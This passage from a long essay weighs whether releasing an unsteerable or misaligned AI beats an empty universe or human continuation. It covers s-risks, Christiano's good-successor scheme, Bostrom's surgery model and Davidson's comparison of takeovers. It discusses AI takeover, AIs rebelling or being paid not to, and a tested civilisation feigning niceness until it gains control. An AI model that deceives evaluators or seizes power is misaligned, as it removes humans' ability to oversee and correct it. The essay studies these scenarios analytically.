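Christiano also objected that an AI might care slightly about weaker beings, as humans do, and so spare us and leave us a tiny share of the universe. This would matter enormously to people now alive but would change the future's value very little on the impersonal view. If the AI left humanity a trillionth of the universe's resources and value were proportional to resources, the future would gain about 0.000000000001 on the scale. People can therefore disagree sharply about whether an AI would spare us and still agree that its future is worth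 roughly 0.

### Room that other life might have used

An AI of no moral value would do little harm to the rest of the universe if it stayed on Earth, but if it expanded, it would use up stars and planets where other life might have lived. A commenter on Christiano's essay about good successors concluded that if valuable alien life could exist in the region we might reach, releasing such an expanding AI would be much worse than destroying ourselves with nuclear weapons, because the weapons would leave the galaxies for others.

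How much other life the AI would displace depends on how common intelligent life is. Soares thinks humans appeared fairly early in the history of the universe. He takes this as weak to moderate evidence that intelligent life arises readily, because expanding civilisations would then eventually fill the universe, and new ones could arise only before that. He guesses that the nearest aliens are more than 100 million light years away, and that humanity's AI could decide the fate of a sphere with a radius of about 250 million light years. If humans died out without releasing an AI, aliens might eventually settle that sphere, or a new intelligent species might evolve within it.

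This raises the baseline for a dying humanity. Suppose, for illustration, that other life has a 20% chance of using our region if we leave it alone, and would make a future worth 0.1. The baseline is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 rather than 0. An AI that made nothing of value would lower the expected value of the future by 0.02, even though everyone on Earth was going to die anyway.

The argument has several weak points. Life may be so rare that the AI would displace nobody. Other civilisations may also lose control of their own AIs, which could then fill our region with the same worthless stuff. Soares's wild guess is that about a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves this way. Aliens also might not be kind. Soares expects a randomly chosen alien species to make a future much better than an empty one, though far less good than the one humans would make without superintelligence,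 but there are no known aliens to test this against. If the displaced life would have been miserable, an AI that prevented it would have done some good.

### How an indifferent AI could create suffering

An AI can be indifferent to conscious beings and still create them. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) discusses suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of severe suffering on a scale that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. It cites an estimate that a single star could support $10^{25}$ minds. If only one in a billion were in torment, that would be $10^{16}$ minds, more than a million times the number of people alive today.

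Pain is widespread among animals, and Sotala and Gloor take this as a sign that it may be the simplest way to avoid damage and learn from mistakes. A superintelligence might build worker robots, or problem-solving programs without bodies, and give them something like pain if that made them work better, even if it didn't want them to suffer. People who write about s-risks call such parts of a larger system "suffering subroutines" if they can suffer.

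Humans sometimes hold back from causing pain because they feel empathy, which evolved in creatures that had to get along with each other. A superintelligence with no rivals might never have needed empathy. If attempts to give it human values failed, it might see nothing wrong with using vast numbers of suffering workers. Sotala and Gloor point out that an AI that cared only about humans could do the same, since its workers wouldn't be human. They also discuss harm to minds inside a computer, which Bostrom called "mindcrime". For example, an AI trying to predict how people would behave might simulate them in enough detail for the simulated people to suffer.

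The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls this kind of suffering incidental, because it is an unintended consequence of pursuing another goal. The guide distinguishes it from agential s-risks, where someone causes harm on purpose, and from natural s-risks, where suffering arises without anyone's intervention.

How common suffering subroutines would be depends on what it takes to suffer. If quite simple programs can suffer, an AI that didn't care would probably create a great many of them by accident. If suffering requires something more specific, such as a particular kind of model of oneself, there might be very few. Doubting that AIs will be conscious makes an empty universe seem more likely but suffering less likely. Someone who agrees with Soares that AIs will almost never be conscious therefore has less reason to worry about their sentient workers than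 someone who agrees with Barnett that consciousness comes easily.

A future can contain an astronomical amount of suffering and still be better than an empty one. Sotala and Gloor note that a classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, might accept great suffering in exchange for even greater happiness. Such a utilitarian would reject a future in which miserable lives outnumbered happy ones over the whole of time. A civilisation that wants its members to flourish will have at least some happy lives to weigh against the miserable ones, but an AI that makes minds only as tools might not. Those minds could feel pleasure as well as pain, since both can guide behaviour, but nobody would be trying to make the pleasure outweigh the pain.

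### Why almost human values may be worse than alien ones

Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, has argued that an AI with roughly human values could be worse than one with completely unrelated goals. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips has no use for conscious minds except as tools. An AI with nearly human values might deliberately fill the universe with minds, and a single mistake about how to treat them could then be disastrous. Tomasik calls such cases near misses.

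If developers taught an AI exactly which experiences are wonderful and which are horrible, but a coding mistake reversed the scale, the AI would know how to make minds suffer and have a reason to do it. An AI that learned that people want human life to continue, but not that they want it to be worth living, might keep trillions of miserable people alive. An AI that had learned nothing about humans would be unlikely to do either.

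Yudkowsky's argument implies that most mistakes of this sort lead to nothing of value, and Tomasik argues that some lead to something much worse. Soares raises the same possibility for aliens who share some of our values. They might make a worse universe than a random AI would, because they are more likely to care about the things that matter to us, whether to promote them or to destroy them. On balance, though, he guesses that these shared values make the aliens better than the AI.

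The reader who gave dystopia a 30% chance was thinking of current training methods, in which developers often train AIs to predict humans, or to pursue some other goal that involves human concerns without being what humans really want. The reader expected that an AI pushing such a goal to an extreme would produce something that involved people and was horrible for them. A defender of Soares's estimate replied that a conscious mind is complicated, and an AI would need very specific goals to build one. The defender argued that many more unconscious than conscious arrangements of matter have something to do with predicting humans.

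I find this reply fairly convincing for goals that are wrong in many random ways, because random errors would probably destroy whatever made the AI want conscious minds. It doesn't help much with a reversed scale, which keeps all the complicated parts intact and changes only what the AI does with them. The likelihood of a near miss therefore depends on what kinds of mistakes developers make, which we can't learn by counting possible arrangements of matter.

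An AI could pick up bad human values along with good ones. In the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano suggested that an AI might have a trace of kindness towards weak beings. Another participant asked why it wouldn't also have a trace of other human preferences, such as enjoying the suffering of enemies or exercising arbitrary power over people. This participant thought he might prefer an AI that killed everyone to one that acted on such a mixture. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about humans in ways we would hate. He was objecting only to the claim that it wouldn't care about us at all.

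An unsteerable AI may end up with values close to human ones without anyone choosing them. Training it on human writing may give it many human concepts and some human wishes, but its makers would have no control over how these fit together. Someone who mainly fears suffering might therefore prefer an AI with thoroughly alien goals, even though it would be less likely to make a wonderful future.

### How much suffering would reverse the verdict

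A small chance of terrible suffering can decide whether releasing an AI is better than leaving the universe empty. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an unsteered AI has a 97% chance of leaving the universe empty, a 2% chance of making a future as good as the aligned one, and a 1% chance of making a future full of suffering, worth $-s$. The expected value of release is

$$0.97\times 0 + 0.02\times 1 - 0.01\times s = 0.02 - 0.01s.$$

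This is above 0 only if $s$ is less than 2. Someone who prefers an empty universe to a two-thirds chance of the aligned-AI future and a one-third chance of the suffering one puts $s$ above 2, so she should not release the AI. If humanity can continue at a value of 0.5, holding back is better even if $s$ is 0. If other life raises the baseline to 0.02, as in the earlier example, release is the worse choice for any $s$ above 0.

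The limit on $s$ is the chance of a good future divided by the chance of a suffering one. If the chance of a good future stays at 2%, reducing the chance of a suffering one from 1% to 0.1% raises the limit from 2 to 20, while increasing it to 4% lowers the limit to 0.5. In all three cases the AI most probably leaves the universe empty, so knowing the most likely outcome isn't enough to decide whether to create it.

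The same sum shows how partial steering could backfire. Suppose developers learn just enough about an AI's values to raise the chance of a good future from 2% to 9%, but near misses raise the chance of suffering from 1% to 6%. Releasing the AI is now worth $0.09 - 0.06s$, which is better than releasing the unsteered AI only if $s$ is below 1.4. Someone who puts $s$ at 1.8 would release the unsteered AI into a dying world, since that is worth +0.002, but not the partly steered one, which is worth −0.018. A larger chance of success is therefore not enough to justify partial steering, though this example doesn't show that partial steering is harmful in practice.

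Nobody can estimate the real numbers with much confidence, because no one has seen a powerful AI remake a galaxy and there is no record of how often it goes well. The chance of suffering also depends on what can suffer, which is still disputed. Direct guesses are unreliable too. The reader who settled on 60% for an unconscious universe and 30% for a dystopia said the split would have been closer to even without other people's opinions. Telling a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance is even harder, but that difference moves the limit on $s$ from 2 to 20.

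The value of $s$ is partly a moral judgement, so better evidence about AI wouldn't settle it. For a classical utilitarian, $s$ would be 1 if the suffering future contained as much suffering as the aligned one contained happiness. It could be much smaller if the suffering were confined to a few subroutines, or larger if an AI devoted whole galaxies to torment. Sotala and Gloor describe the view that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. On that view no finite $s$ is large enough, and any real chance of torture makes an empty universe preferable to release. They also describe a view found in Buddhism and Epicureanism on which happiness is the absence of suffering. People who hold this view have no reason to think even the aligned-AI future is better than an empty universe, so the scale can't represent their view. People who think it is bad to create miserable lives but not good to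 create happy ones may reach a similar conclusion.

Sotala has written that his ethics focus on suffering, and that if an unaligned AI took over, he would be happy as long as it didn't create a lot more suffering. A total utilitarian would think losing the rest of the future was a catastrophe even if the AI hurt nobody.

### Whether suffering would be useful, and whether humans would avoid it

One reply to the fear of suffering subroutines is that a superintelligence could presumably design much better controls than evolution did, and might not need pain for any of them. Pain works well enough for animals, but it also distracts them and can continue long after it has stopped being useful. An engineer can make a robot avoid a hot surface with a temperature sensor and an instruction to move away. If Soares is right that consciousness depends on an odd shortcut in our own development, a superintelligence's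 best subroutines may not feel anything.

This makes widespread suffering less likely, but I don't think the chance is negligible. In a complicated enough system, an efficient warning signal could be a kind of pain. And an AI that didn't care about suffering would have no reason to give up even a tiny improvement in performance to prevent it. The argument from efficiency also doesn't apply to near misses, where the AI creates minds for their own sake, or to cruelty, where suffering is the aim.

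Another reply is that humans may create a lot of suffering too. They already raise animals in factory farms, and they could spread wild animals to other planets or mistreat digital minds. Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence could prevent some kinds of suffering as well as cause others. A comparison between an unsteered AI and a future in which humanity continues should therefore include the harm humans might do.

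This weakens the case against release only if the risks are similar in size. Soares's odds imply about a 1% chance that undisturbed humans without superintelligence would make a future worse than an empty one, and almost no chance that a misaligned AI would. His reader's estimate of 30% for the AI would make the AI a much larger risk than the humans. Humans can also notice that they are causing suffering and change their minds, as some people have done about factory farming, but nobody can correct an unsteerable AI after its release.

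Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce the risk of extinction without raising the risk of astronomical suffering, or the reverse. Holding back an unsteerable AI is such a measure if humanity can survive without it. If humanity is dying out, trading one risk against the other is unavoidable. The suffering that future humans might have caused then no longer counts against holding back, because there will be no humans to cause it.

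## The view that some unsteered AIs would be good successors

Barnett thinks unaligned AIs would make about as good a future as aligned ones, while Yudkowsky thinks nearly all of them would make a worthless one. In a 2018 essay on when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable, Paul Christiano argued that people could reasonably hand the universe to some unaligned AIs but not to others, and that hardly anyone had tried to work out which. Christiano, who worked at OpenAI at the time, spent most of his effort on aligned AI but considered an unaligned good successor a plausible fallback.

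His tentative guess was that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover 25% of the expected value that people lose by building them instead of aligned ones. He was very uncertain and thought that more reflection could take the figure down to 0% or up to more than 90%. On the scale used here, 25% is a score of about 0.25 if an AI that did nothing of value would score 0.

It isn't entirely clear whether the 25% describes the AIs people would build without considering their character or the ones they would build after looking for a good successor. The calculations here treat the figure as an average over AIs that nobody has selected. On the other reading, an unselected AI would be worth less than 0.25.

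### How good a good successor has to be

Christiano's definition compares a good successor with a gamble that has a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor has to make a future worth more than 0.9. Christiano was thinking mostly about what the successor would do with the other stars and galaxies, so an AI could meet his definition without doing much good for the people alive when it took over.

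*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary that a human wrote with help from GPT-3 and GPT-4, criticizes Christiano for giving little support for his choice of a 10% chance of extinction. The choice matters because a 50% chance would lower the threshold to 0.5, and many more AIs would then count as good successors.

A competent aligned AI easily qualifies as a good successor, because people who hand power to it don't really give up control. One reader wondered whether any good successor would have to be aligned in some sense, since people would be happy with it only if it roughly shared their values. The answer depends on what "aligned" means. Christiano counts an AI as aligned if it is trying to please its user, even if it buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. An AI that ignored everyone's wishes would be unaligned by this definition, even if it filled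 the galaxies with wonderful lives.

### Wanting good things and deserving concern

Christiano thinks that whether an AI deserves moral concern may be related in some complicated way to whether it wants good things, but that the long-run future depends mostly on what it wants. He worries that compassionate people will argue that an AI's welfare matters and slip into arguing that we should be happy with whatever it chooses to do. People on both sides of the dispute might want morally valuable AIs to fill the universe eventually, but they disagree about whether to hand the universe to whatever AI they can build today.

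In the discussion of his essay, he went further and said that an AI's preferences matter far more than its experience. If people aren't happy for an AI to get what it wants, he doubts that a chance overlap between its goals and theirs will produce much value. Even if the AI happened to make objects that were conscious and enjoyed their existence, he would expect too few good experiences to matter because nobody would be trying to create them, which is much the same reason Barnett's critic gave. A reader objected that many artificial creatures with muddled preferences and valuable experiences, rather than a single agent, might decide the future, in which case their experiences would matter a lot.

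Christiano also distrusts the feeling that we should be glad for our AI descendants whatever they do. He thinks it comes from picturing AIs as children, and that picturing them as corporations would be just as accurate. An optimist imagines automated children spreading through space and making strange art. An automated PepsiCo could also spread through space, pursuing profit or some garbled remnant of it long after its customers were gone. That might be valuable in itself, but it isn't obvious. He says neither comparison is accurate, and uses the corporation mainly to counter the intuition that comes from picturing AIs as children.

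Barnett quotes this passage in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* and suspects that stereotypes affect the other side too. Based on his own Twitter poll, he thinks the image of the paperclip maximiser is a major reason many effective altruists expect unaligned AIs to create very little value. A Twitter poll is weak evidence, but he and Christiano agree that people can rely on a vivid picture instead of an argument.

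Sympathy for an AI becomes more dangerous once developers can optimise the AI to attract it. Christiano imagines an AI with the aims of a corporation that is much better than humans at seeming human, so that anyone who doubts it looks like a moral monster. People moved by such an AI would learn how well it appeals to them, but not what it would do with the galaxies. He also acknowledges the opposite risk, that humans can be terrible to creatures that do deserve sympathy. He wants people to study what kind of AI they have made, and to treat it compassionately while they are unsure whether it can suffer.

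### An AI as a kind of alien

Many alignment researchers Christiano met believed that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. His first argument against this view starts from the golden rule. He wants to help people in extreme poverty and animals in factory farms, who can offer him little in return, largely because he would want help if he were in their place. He feels similarly about aliens, and would be as uneasy about Earth cheating the inhabitants of Alpha Centauri as about one country cheating another.

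Humanity's relation to an unaligned AI may be like its relation to aliens. Humans have all the power because they were here first. If they use it to refuse every unaligned AI, they may run a significant risk of dying out or of building an AI that nobody likes. Humans who are considerate towards other civilisations might prefer to let the unaligned AI have the universe. Christiano would find this argument extremely compelling if the AI came from exactly the same distribution of possible civilisations as humanity did. It almost certainly doesn't, which he says makes the situation very confusing.

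*Philosophical Cyborg* objects that the golden rule breaks down when an AI can't or won't reciprocate. This is a weak objection to Christiano's version, which already covers the poor and animals, who may be unable to reciprocate. The doubt about where the AI comes from is more serious. A person who asks what she would want in an alien's place can imagine being someone who evolved, grew up among others and hoped that strangers would be kind, but she may have no idea what it would be like to be an automated company such as PepsiCo.

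### Swapping worlds through simulations

To find an AI that does come from roughly the same distribution, Christiano describes a scheme that he himself calls implausible and completely insane. He doesn't expect anyone to build it. He wants to show that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors, because if there are any, there are probably many, and it becomes important to find the boundary. The scheme has four steps:

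1. Engineers simulate an Earth and keep waiting or restarting until evolution produces intelligent creatures with a civilisation.
2. Shortly before this civilisation becomes as mature as ours, the engineers test whether it is "nice". A nice civilisation is one that would itself give control to simulated aliens rather than risk extinction.
3. If the civilisation fails the test, they start again.
4. If it passes, they show its members the real world and hand over the keys.

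The simulated people count as an AI because they run on computers. They might live a thousand times as fast as their makers, so they could soon overtake them. An ecological disaster wouldn't threaten their bodies. If they later built an AI of their own, it wouldn't think much faster than they did, so they should find it easier to align.

If every civilisation in the universe followed the scheme, each would give up its home and receive another inside some other civilisation's computers. Christiano thinks this would be much better for everyone than each civilisation accepting a 10% chance of extinction. He is sceptical that leaving one's own universe for an alien simulation would be a catastrophe, though some people might consider it one.

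Without the test in step 2, mean civilisations would keep their own worlds and collect new ones from the nice civilisations. The test limits the exchange to civilisations that would do the same for others. It also requires more attempts, because if only one civilisation in ten would accept the deal, the engineers need about ten attempts to find one.

Handing over this world doesn't cause any alien to hand over another, so the exchange seems to give nobody a reason to go first. Christiano has two answers. Updateless decision theory tells an agent to follow the policy it would have chosen before learning its own position, and a general policy of swapping looks good from that point of view. His second answer is for people who care only about what their choices cause. They can't be sure they are the engineers outside the simulation. They might be simulated people being tested for kindness, who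 get out by being willing to hand over control. The engineers would lose something by being nice, but the simulated people would gain a lot, and he thinks the combined bargain is probably better than a 10% risk of extinction.

One reader worried that Christiano might count the same intuition twice, by valuing aliens for their own sake and also helping them because decision theory favours a swap. Christiano replied that the golden rule appeals to him before he has separated values from decision theory. If he learned that decision theory fully explained this appeal, he would treat the appeal as weaker evidence that he values aliens for their own sake.

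The same reader distinguished successors that are directly good, because we would like what they do with this part of the universe, from those that are indirectly good, because giving them control somehow leads to aligned AIs gaining control elsewhere. Christiano leaned weakly towards the indirect kind. Anyone who finds these forms of decision theory unconvincing can count only on the direct kind, and has to ask how good the simulated civilisation's future would be.

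Christiano suspects that a simulated civilisation's moral value doesn't depend on fine details of the simulation. It would be odd if a civilisation lost its moral value because its planets were 10% smaller than ours on average, or because the engineers had picked random events that favoured life. Even a reader who thought human values are complex and fragile allowed that rerunning evolution might produce a good successor, though he expected that a randomly generated AI would not be one.

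### Whether anyone can test for niceness

The scheme depends heavily on the test, and *Philosophical Cyborg* argues that Christiano says too little about how to judge niceness. He gives the word one fairly precise meaning, a willingness to pass control on to a nice civilisation. But a civilisation could be willing to do that and still be cruel to its animals, or want a universe that humans would find horribly dull. The test would have to cover much more than the exchange to show that a civilisation's future was worth 0.9.

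A simulated civilisation that suspected a test could also act nicely until it had control. Christiano says the engineers need to see how it behaves when it believes its situation is real, so they might have to give it a false fossil record and a plausible sky. He grants that his argument depends partly on how well the engineers can read its intentions.

Another reader pointed out that niceness is recursive. The aliens have to test their own candidates properly before handing over control, and those candidates have to test theirs, because handing the universe to a civilisation that will pass it to just anybody amounts to handing it to a random civilisation. The reader pictured civilisations as points in a network, each with some chance of passing control to others and some chance of ending the chain, by going extinct or by building an aligned AI.

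A small example with invented numbers shows how much this asks of the test. Suppose a nice civilisation has a 30% chance of aligning an AI by itself and otherwise hands control to a simulated one. Let $h$ be the chance that the test has picked another civilisation just like it. If the test is wrong, the future is worth 0, and if anyone in the chain builds an aligned AI, the future is worth 1. The expected value $V$ of handing over control is then

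$$V = h\,(0.3 + 0.7V), \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{0.3h}{1-0.7h}.$$

The handover is worth about 0.73 if the test is right 90% of the time, and 0.23 if it is right half the time, because every later civilisation in the chain may also choose badly. The test has to be right about 97% of the time for the handover to reach Christiano's threshold of 0.9.

Christiano and the reader disagreed about how hard such a test would be. Christiano argued that if the engineers could rerun evolution, they could also put the aliens in many different situations, observe what they did, and recruit some of them to explain how their society makes important decisions. The reader replied that the engineers can't simply watch the decisive moment. By the time the aliens are choosing a successor, computers will be doing much of their thinking, and the aliens will be running large simulations of their own. If the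 engineers had enough computing power to reproduce all that, the aliens' civilisation would have to use less computing power than theirs, so control could only ever pass to smaller civilisations. Otherwise, the engineers have to predict what the aliens would do.

The reader thought such predictions might be about as difficult as alignment. People who understood alien societies that well might be able to use that knowledge to align AIs made from simulated evolution. Christiano thought the engineers could often fake the parts that need the most computation, because simulating somebody who believes she has seen the result of an enormous computation should take much less computing power than carrying it out. That seems right for one person and one result, but less convincing for a whole civilisation that has delegated most of its thinking to machines.

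The test could do great harm even if it worked. Rerunning evolution might create vast numbers of animals and people who can suffer, and *Philosophical Cyborg* notes that nested simulations would multiply them. The engineers would also have to decide what to do with the civilisations that failed.

### What survives when no aligned AI is available

The threshold of 0.9 comes from comparing a successor against a good chance of getting an aligned AI. That chance isn't available in the forced choice, so an AI only has to be better than the baseline. An average unsteered AI, valued at 0.25, is far from a good successor but still better than an empty universe. If humanity would otherwise continue without advanced AI, releasing the AI is better only if that human future is worth less than 0.25. If the human future is worth 0.5, as in the earlier examples, holding back is clearly right.

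Christiano's range is wide enough to change some of these answers. At 0, there would be no reason to release the AI even if humanity were dying out. Above 0.9, an AI that nobody had examined would qualify as a good successor on average, and would also be better than human life valued at 0.5. His range doesn't go below 0, so it leaves out the fear that unsteered AIs would cause so much suffering that an empty universe would be better.

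He said that people should strongly prefer an aligned AI even if they knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor, because an aligned AI lets them think longer before they do anything irreversible. That reason does not apply when no aligned AI is available.

Christiano's plan B fits a developer who can check an AI's values but can't steer them, since she can discard AIs until one passes. Suppose (as another invented example) that a quarter of the AIs she could build would make a future worth 1 and the rest a future worth 0, which gives the average of 0.25. Suppose also that her test passes every good AI and a fraction $f$ of the bad ones. An AI that passes is then worth

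$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.75f}.$$

To reach 0.9, her test can let through at most one bad AI in 27, but to beat human life at 0.5, it only has to let through fewer than one in three.

Part of the golden-rule argument still applies when no one can test the AI. Someone who knew that an AI came from a process much like the one that produced humanity would have some reason to expect a civilisation of about average decency, even if she couldn't examine the AI itself. This is the random handover that Christiano's reader warned against, but in a dying world a random civilisation may still be better than none. The argument gives little support to an AI that developers had trained to do profitable work, because its origins would be quite unlike ours.

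### Which misaligned AIs to prefer

Later writers have asked whether people could make a good successor more likely without solving alignment. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *Project Ideas*, considers a world where alignment is very hard and people fail to coordinate against building misaligned AI. He would still prefer some kinds of misaligned AI to others, and wants research into which properties to hope for. He thinks this research overlaps heavily with work on making AIs good at cooperation. In his scenario a misaligned AI arrives anyway, so a better one would be an improvement. This doesn't show that anyone should release such an AI if they could avoid having any misaligned AI.

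*AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* gives a reason to think such work might succeed. AI safety researchers aim for human control partly because it seems much easier than making an AI care about what is morally good, but some traits that lead to good outcomes may be about as easy to train as obedience. The essay suggests trying many crude interventions for desirable traits, including obedience, in the hope that at least one works.

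A speaker in the talk *Plan B* said that the Center on Long-Term Risk is particularly interested in preventing spiteful or sadistic goals, which would give an AI a reason to harm others on purpose. The speaker also mentioned Bostrom's idea, similar to Christiano's golden rule, that an AI could aim at an average of what distant civilisations want, in the hope that this is good in general. The AI would need to know something about those civilisations, and its makers would have to get it to care about them.

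Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends making AIs cautious about resources, so that each additional dollar is worth less to them than the last. Such an AI would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. If it were misaligned, people could often pay it not to rebel, because it would prefer a likely modest payment to an unlikely victory. This helps while humans still have something to bargain with, but after release in the sense used here, the AI already has the power it would have rebelled to get.

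All these proposals assume that developers have some influence over an AI's character. If they have none, they can only hope that the AI turns out to have the desirable traits. A little influence could be worth having even if full alignment remained impossible, as long as it didn't raise the chance of a near miss.

### What a takeover says about who took over

People may also have to compare an AI with a human who would otherwise seize power. In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) thinks future AIs will plausibly live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected human would. He argues that current models are much more patient, honest and selfless than people. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, and they still often benefit from immoral behaviour. Developers, however, can design an AI's training data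 to avoid such rewards, and can monitor its actions and even its thoughts. He has some doubts, because more capable AIs will get more training in economically useful work, which could make them less nice, and superhuman ones may be hard to monitor.

The comparison changes once a takeover has happened. As Davidson points out, an AI that seizes power has probably escaped attempts to align it and may have alien values. A human who seizes power probably isn't a random human either, and may well be narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic.

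An invented example shows how large this effect could be for AIs. Suppose 80% of AIs are kind and would make a future worth 0.6, while 20% are ruthless and would make one worth 0.05. The average future would be worth 0.49. If 1% of the kind AIs and 40% of the ruthless ones would seize power given the chance, only one takeover in eleven would be by a kind AI, and the average future after a takeover would be worth 0.1. Seizing power is therefore evidence that an AI is ruthless. An AI that receives power from people who chose to release it hasn't given that evidence, so estimates of how badly an AI takeover would go may be too pessimistic for it.

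Davidson's more hopeful reasons mostly don't apply to an unsteerable AI, because they depend on developers choosing its training data and monitoring its thinking. It might still have the advantage of not having evolved in a world where cruelty was rewarded. The simulated civilisation in Christiano's thought experiment would lack this advantage, because it would have evolved much as humans did.

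## The view that the interests of people now alive decide

On the person-affecting view, what matters is how releasing the AI would go for people who already exist. An AI that killed everyone on Earth would therefore be a terrible choice, even if it then did enough good in the rest of the universe to count as a good successor in Christiano's sense. But people now alive will also die without the AI, most of them within a few decades. Bostrom argues that, from their point of view, even a very dangerous AI can be worth the risk.

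He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. A patient with advanced coronary disease may die on the operating table, but she may have only months to live without the operation. The surgery can therefore lengthen her expected life despite the risk.

### A gamble measured in years

In Bostrom's simplest model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. If they never do, they live another 40 years on average. He gets this figure by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant risk, people would live roughly 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

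If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability $x$ of failure, people can expect $(1-x)\times 1400$ years, which is more than 40 if

$$x < 1-\frac{40}{1400}\approx 97.1\%.$$

The general formula also covers changes in the quality of life. Let $m_0$ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and $m_1$ the risk after a successful launch, and let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be the quality of life in each case. At a constant yearly risk $m$, people live for $1/m$ years on average, so launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

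$$x < 1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}.$$

Bostrom also considers a superintelligence that adds only 20 years to people's lives, perhaps because it fails to stop ageing. This table gives the highest risk of universal death at which launching is still better than not launching.

| Remaining life after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
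| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

If life gets longer but no better, the tolerable risk falls from 97% to 33% when the gain is only 20 years, so the result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. Bostrom considers that figure cautious, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. He repeated the estimate on The a16z Show, but according to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*, neither the interview nor the paper offers clinical evidence that people could live so long. The figure is an estimate of how long people would live if ageing stopped making death more likely, and the model assumes that a successful launch would achieve this.

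If the aligned-AI future is worth 1 and immediate extinction is worth 0, then under these assumptions a future without advanced AI is worth 40/1,400, or about 0.03. The value of 0.5 used in earlier examples makes sense only if later generations count. This is why creating the same AI can look reckless on the impersonal view but attractive on the person-affecting view.

### The limits Bostrom sets

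Bostrom leaves out future generations, digital minds with moral status, aliens, and the possibility that we live in a simulation. In a preface to the forum version of the paper, he warns that other factors would matter to an overall verdict, and that he may never do the impersonal analysis. He also writes that his results don't by themselves support any particular policy.

When critics pressed him, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, like a voting bloc in a "moral parliament", where someone unsure about ethics gives several moral theories a share of the votes.

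Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". If readers object that the paper is reckless, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one view implies, while policymakers may take the paper as a reason to hurry. Another critic predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison and forget the assumptions, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

In Exame's *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* ("everyone dies anyway", 2026), a reporter wrote that by the logic of Bostrom's paper, launching could be mathematically justifiable even with a 96% chance that AI would destroy humanity. Bostrom has said it would be highly misleading to conclude that a risk of up to 97% is "acceptable", since the model shows only when launching raises life expectancy. He is right about the model, but he also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy", and most people think surgery that raises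 life expectancy is a good idea.

### When the AI may neither kill nor help

The simple model assumes that an AI that doesn't kill everyone gives them 1,400 years of life. That is a reasonable simplification for an AI that tries to do what people want, because people want cures. But an unsteerable AI might spare humanity and then do nothing to help it.

The model can be adapted to allow for this (the adaptation and its figures are only an illustration). Let $k$ be the chance that the AI kills everyone, $h$ the chance that it helps them to live for 1,400 years, and $n$ the chance that it leaves them alone with their 40 years. These chances add up to 1, and release raises life expectancy if

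$$1400h+40n>40, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad \frac{h}{k}>\frac{40}{1360}\approx\frac{1}{34}.$$

Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone ($k$ = 0.50), a 48% chance of changing nothing ($n$ = 0.48) and a 2% chance of helping people ($h$ = 0.02). Even so, people can expect an average of 0.02 × 1,400 + 0.48 × 40 = 47.2 years, compared with 40 if nobody releases the AI.

The chance that the AI leaves people alone cancels out of the condition, because those people would live the same lives without it. A low risk of death is therefore not enough to make an AI worth creating. If an AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, a 0.02% chance of helping and otherwise does nothing, people can expect about 39.9 years, slightly less than they could expect without it. In the two-outcome model, they could expect 1,386 years at the same 1% risk of death.

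Bostrom suggests in his paper's conclusion that the tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence could be as high as 100%, since a misaligned AI might not kill everyone. This follows if the survivors get their 1,400 years. If the AI only leaves them as they were, releasing it brings no benefit to offset the risk of death.

The choice now depends on $h$, and the break-even point is about 1.5%. If $h$ is 1% rather than 2%, and the AI is more likely to leave people alone instead, life expectancy after release is 33.6 years and holding back is better. Developers could raise $h$ only by steering the AI and measure it only by checking the AI's values, and they can do neither. They can only guess, and it is hard to see what would justify guessing 2% rather than 1%.

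Christiano's suggestion that an AI might care slightly about weaker beings gives some reason to think $h$ isn't 0. People alive now could live long and healthy lives on a tiny share of the universe's resources, so they can accept a much less generous AI than someone who hopes for a good successor can. But the AI would have to give them medicine or the means to develop it, and an AI that cared only enough not to kill them might do neither.

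A person who is unsure about $h$ needs only her average estimate of it for this calculation. If she is 80% confident that $h$ is 0.1% and 20% confident that it is 10%, her average is about 2.1%. If $k$ is 0.50, she should release the AI, even though she thinks $h$ is probably 0.1% and would consider release a mistake if she were sure of that.

Bostrom's formula uses only positive values for the quality of life, so it leaves out lives worse than death. One critic thought this a serious omission, because an AI that went wrong might keep large numbers of people in inescapable servitude. Suppose that 1 percentage point of the 48% chance of being left alone is instead a chance of 1,400 years in a state as bad as ordinary life is good. The expected total is then 28 − 14 + 18.8 = 32.8 years of ordinary life, and people are better off without the AI.

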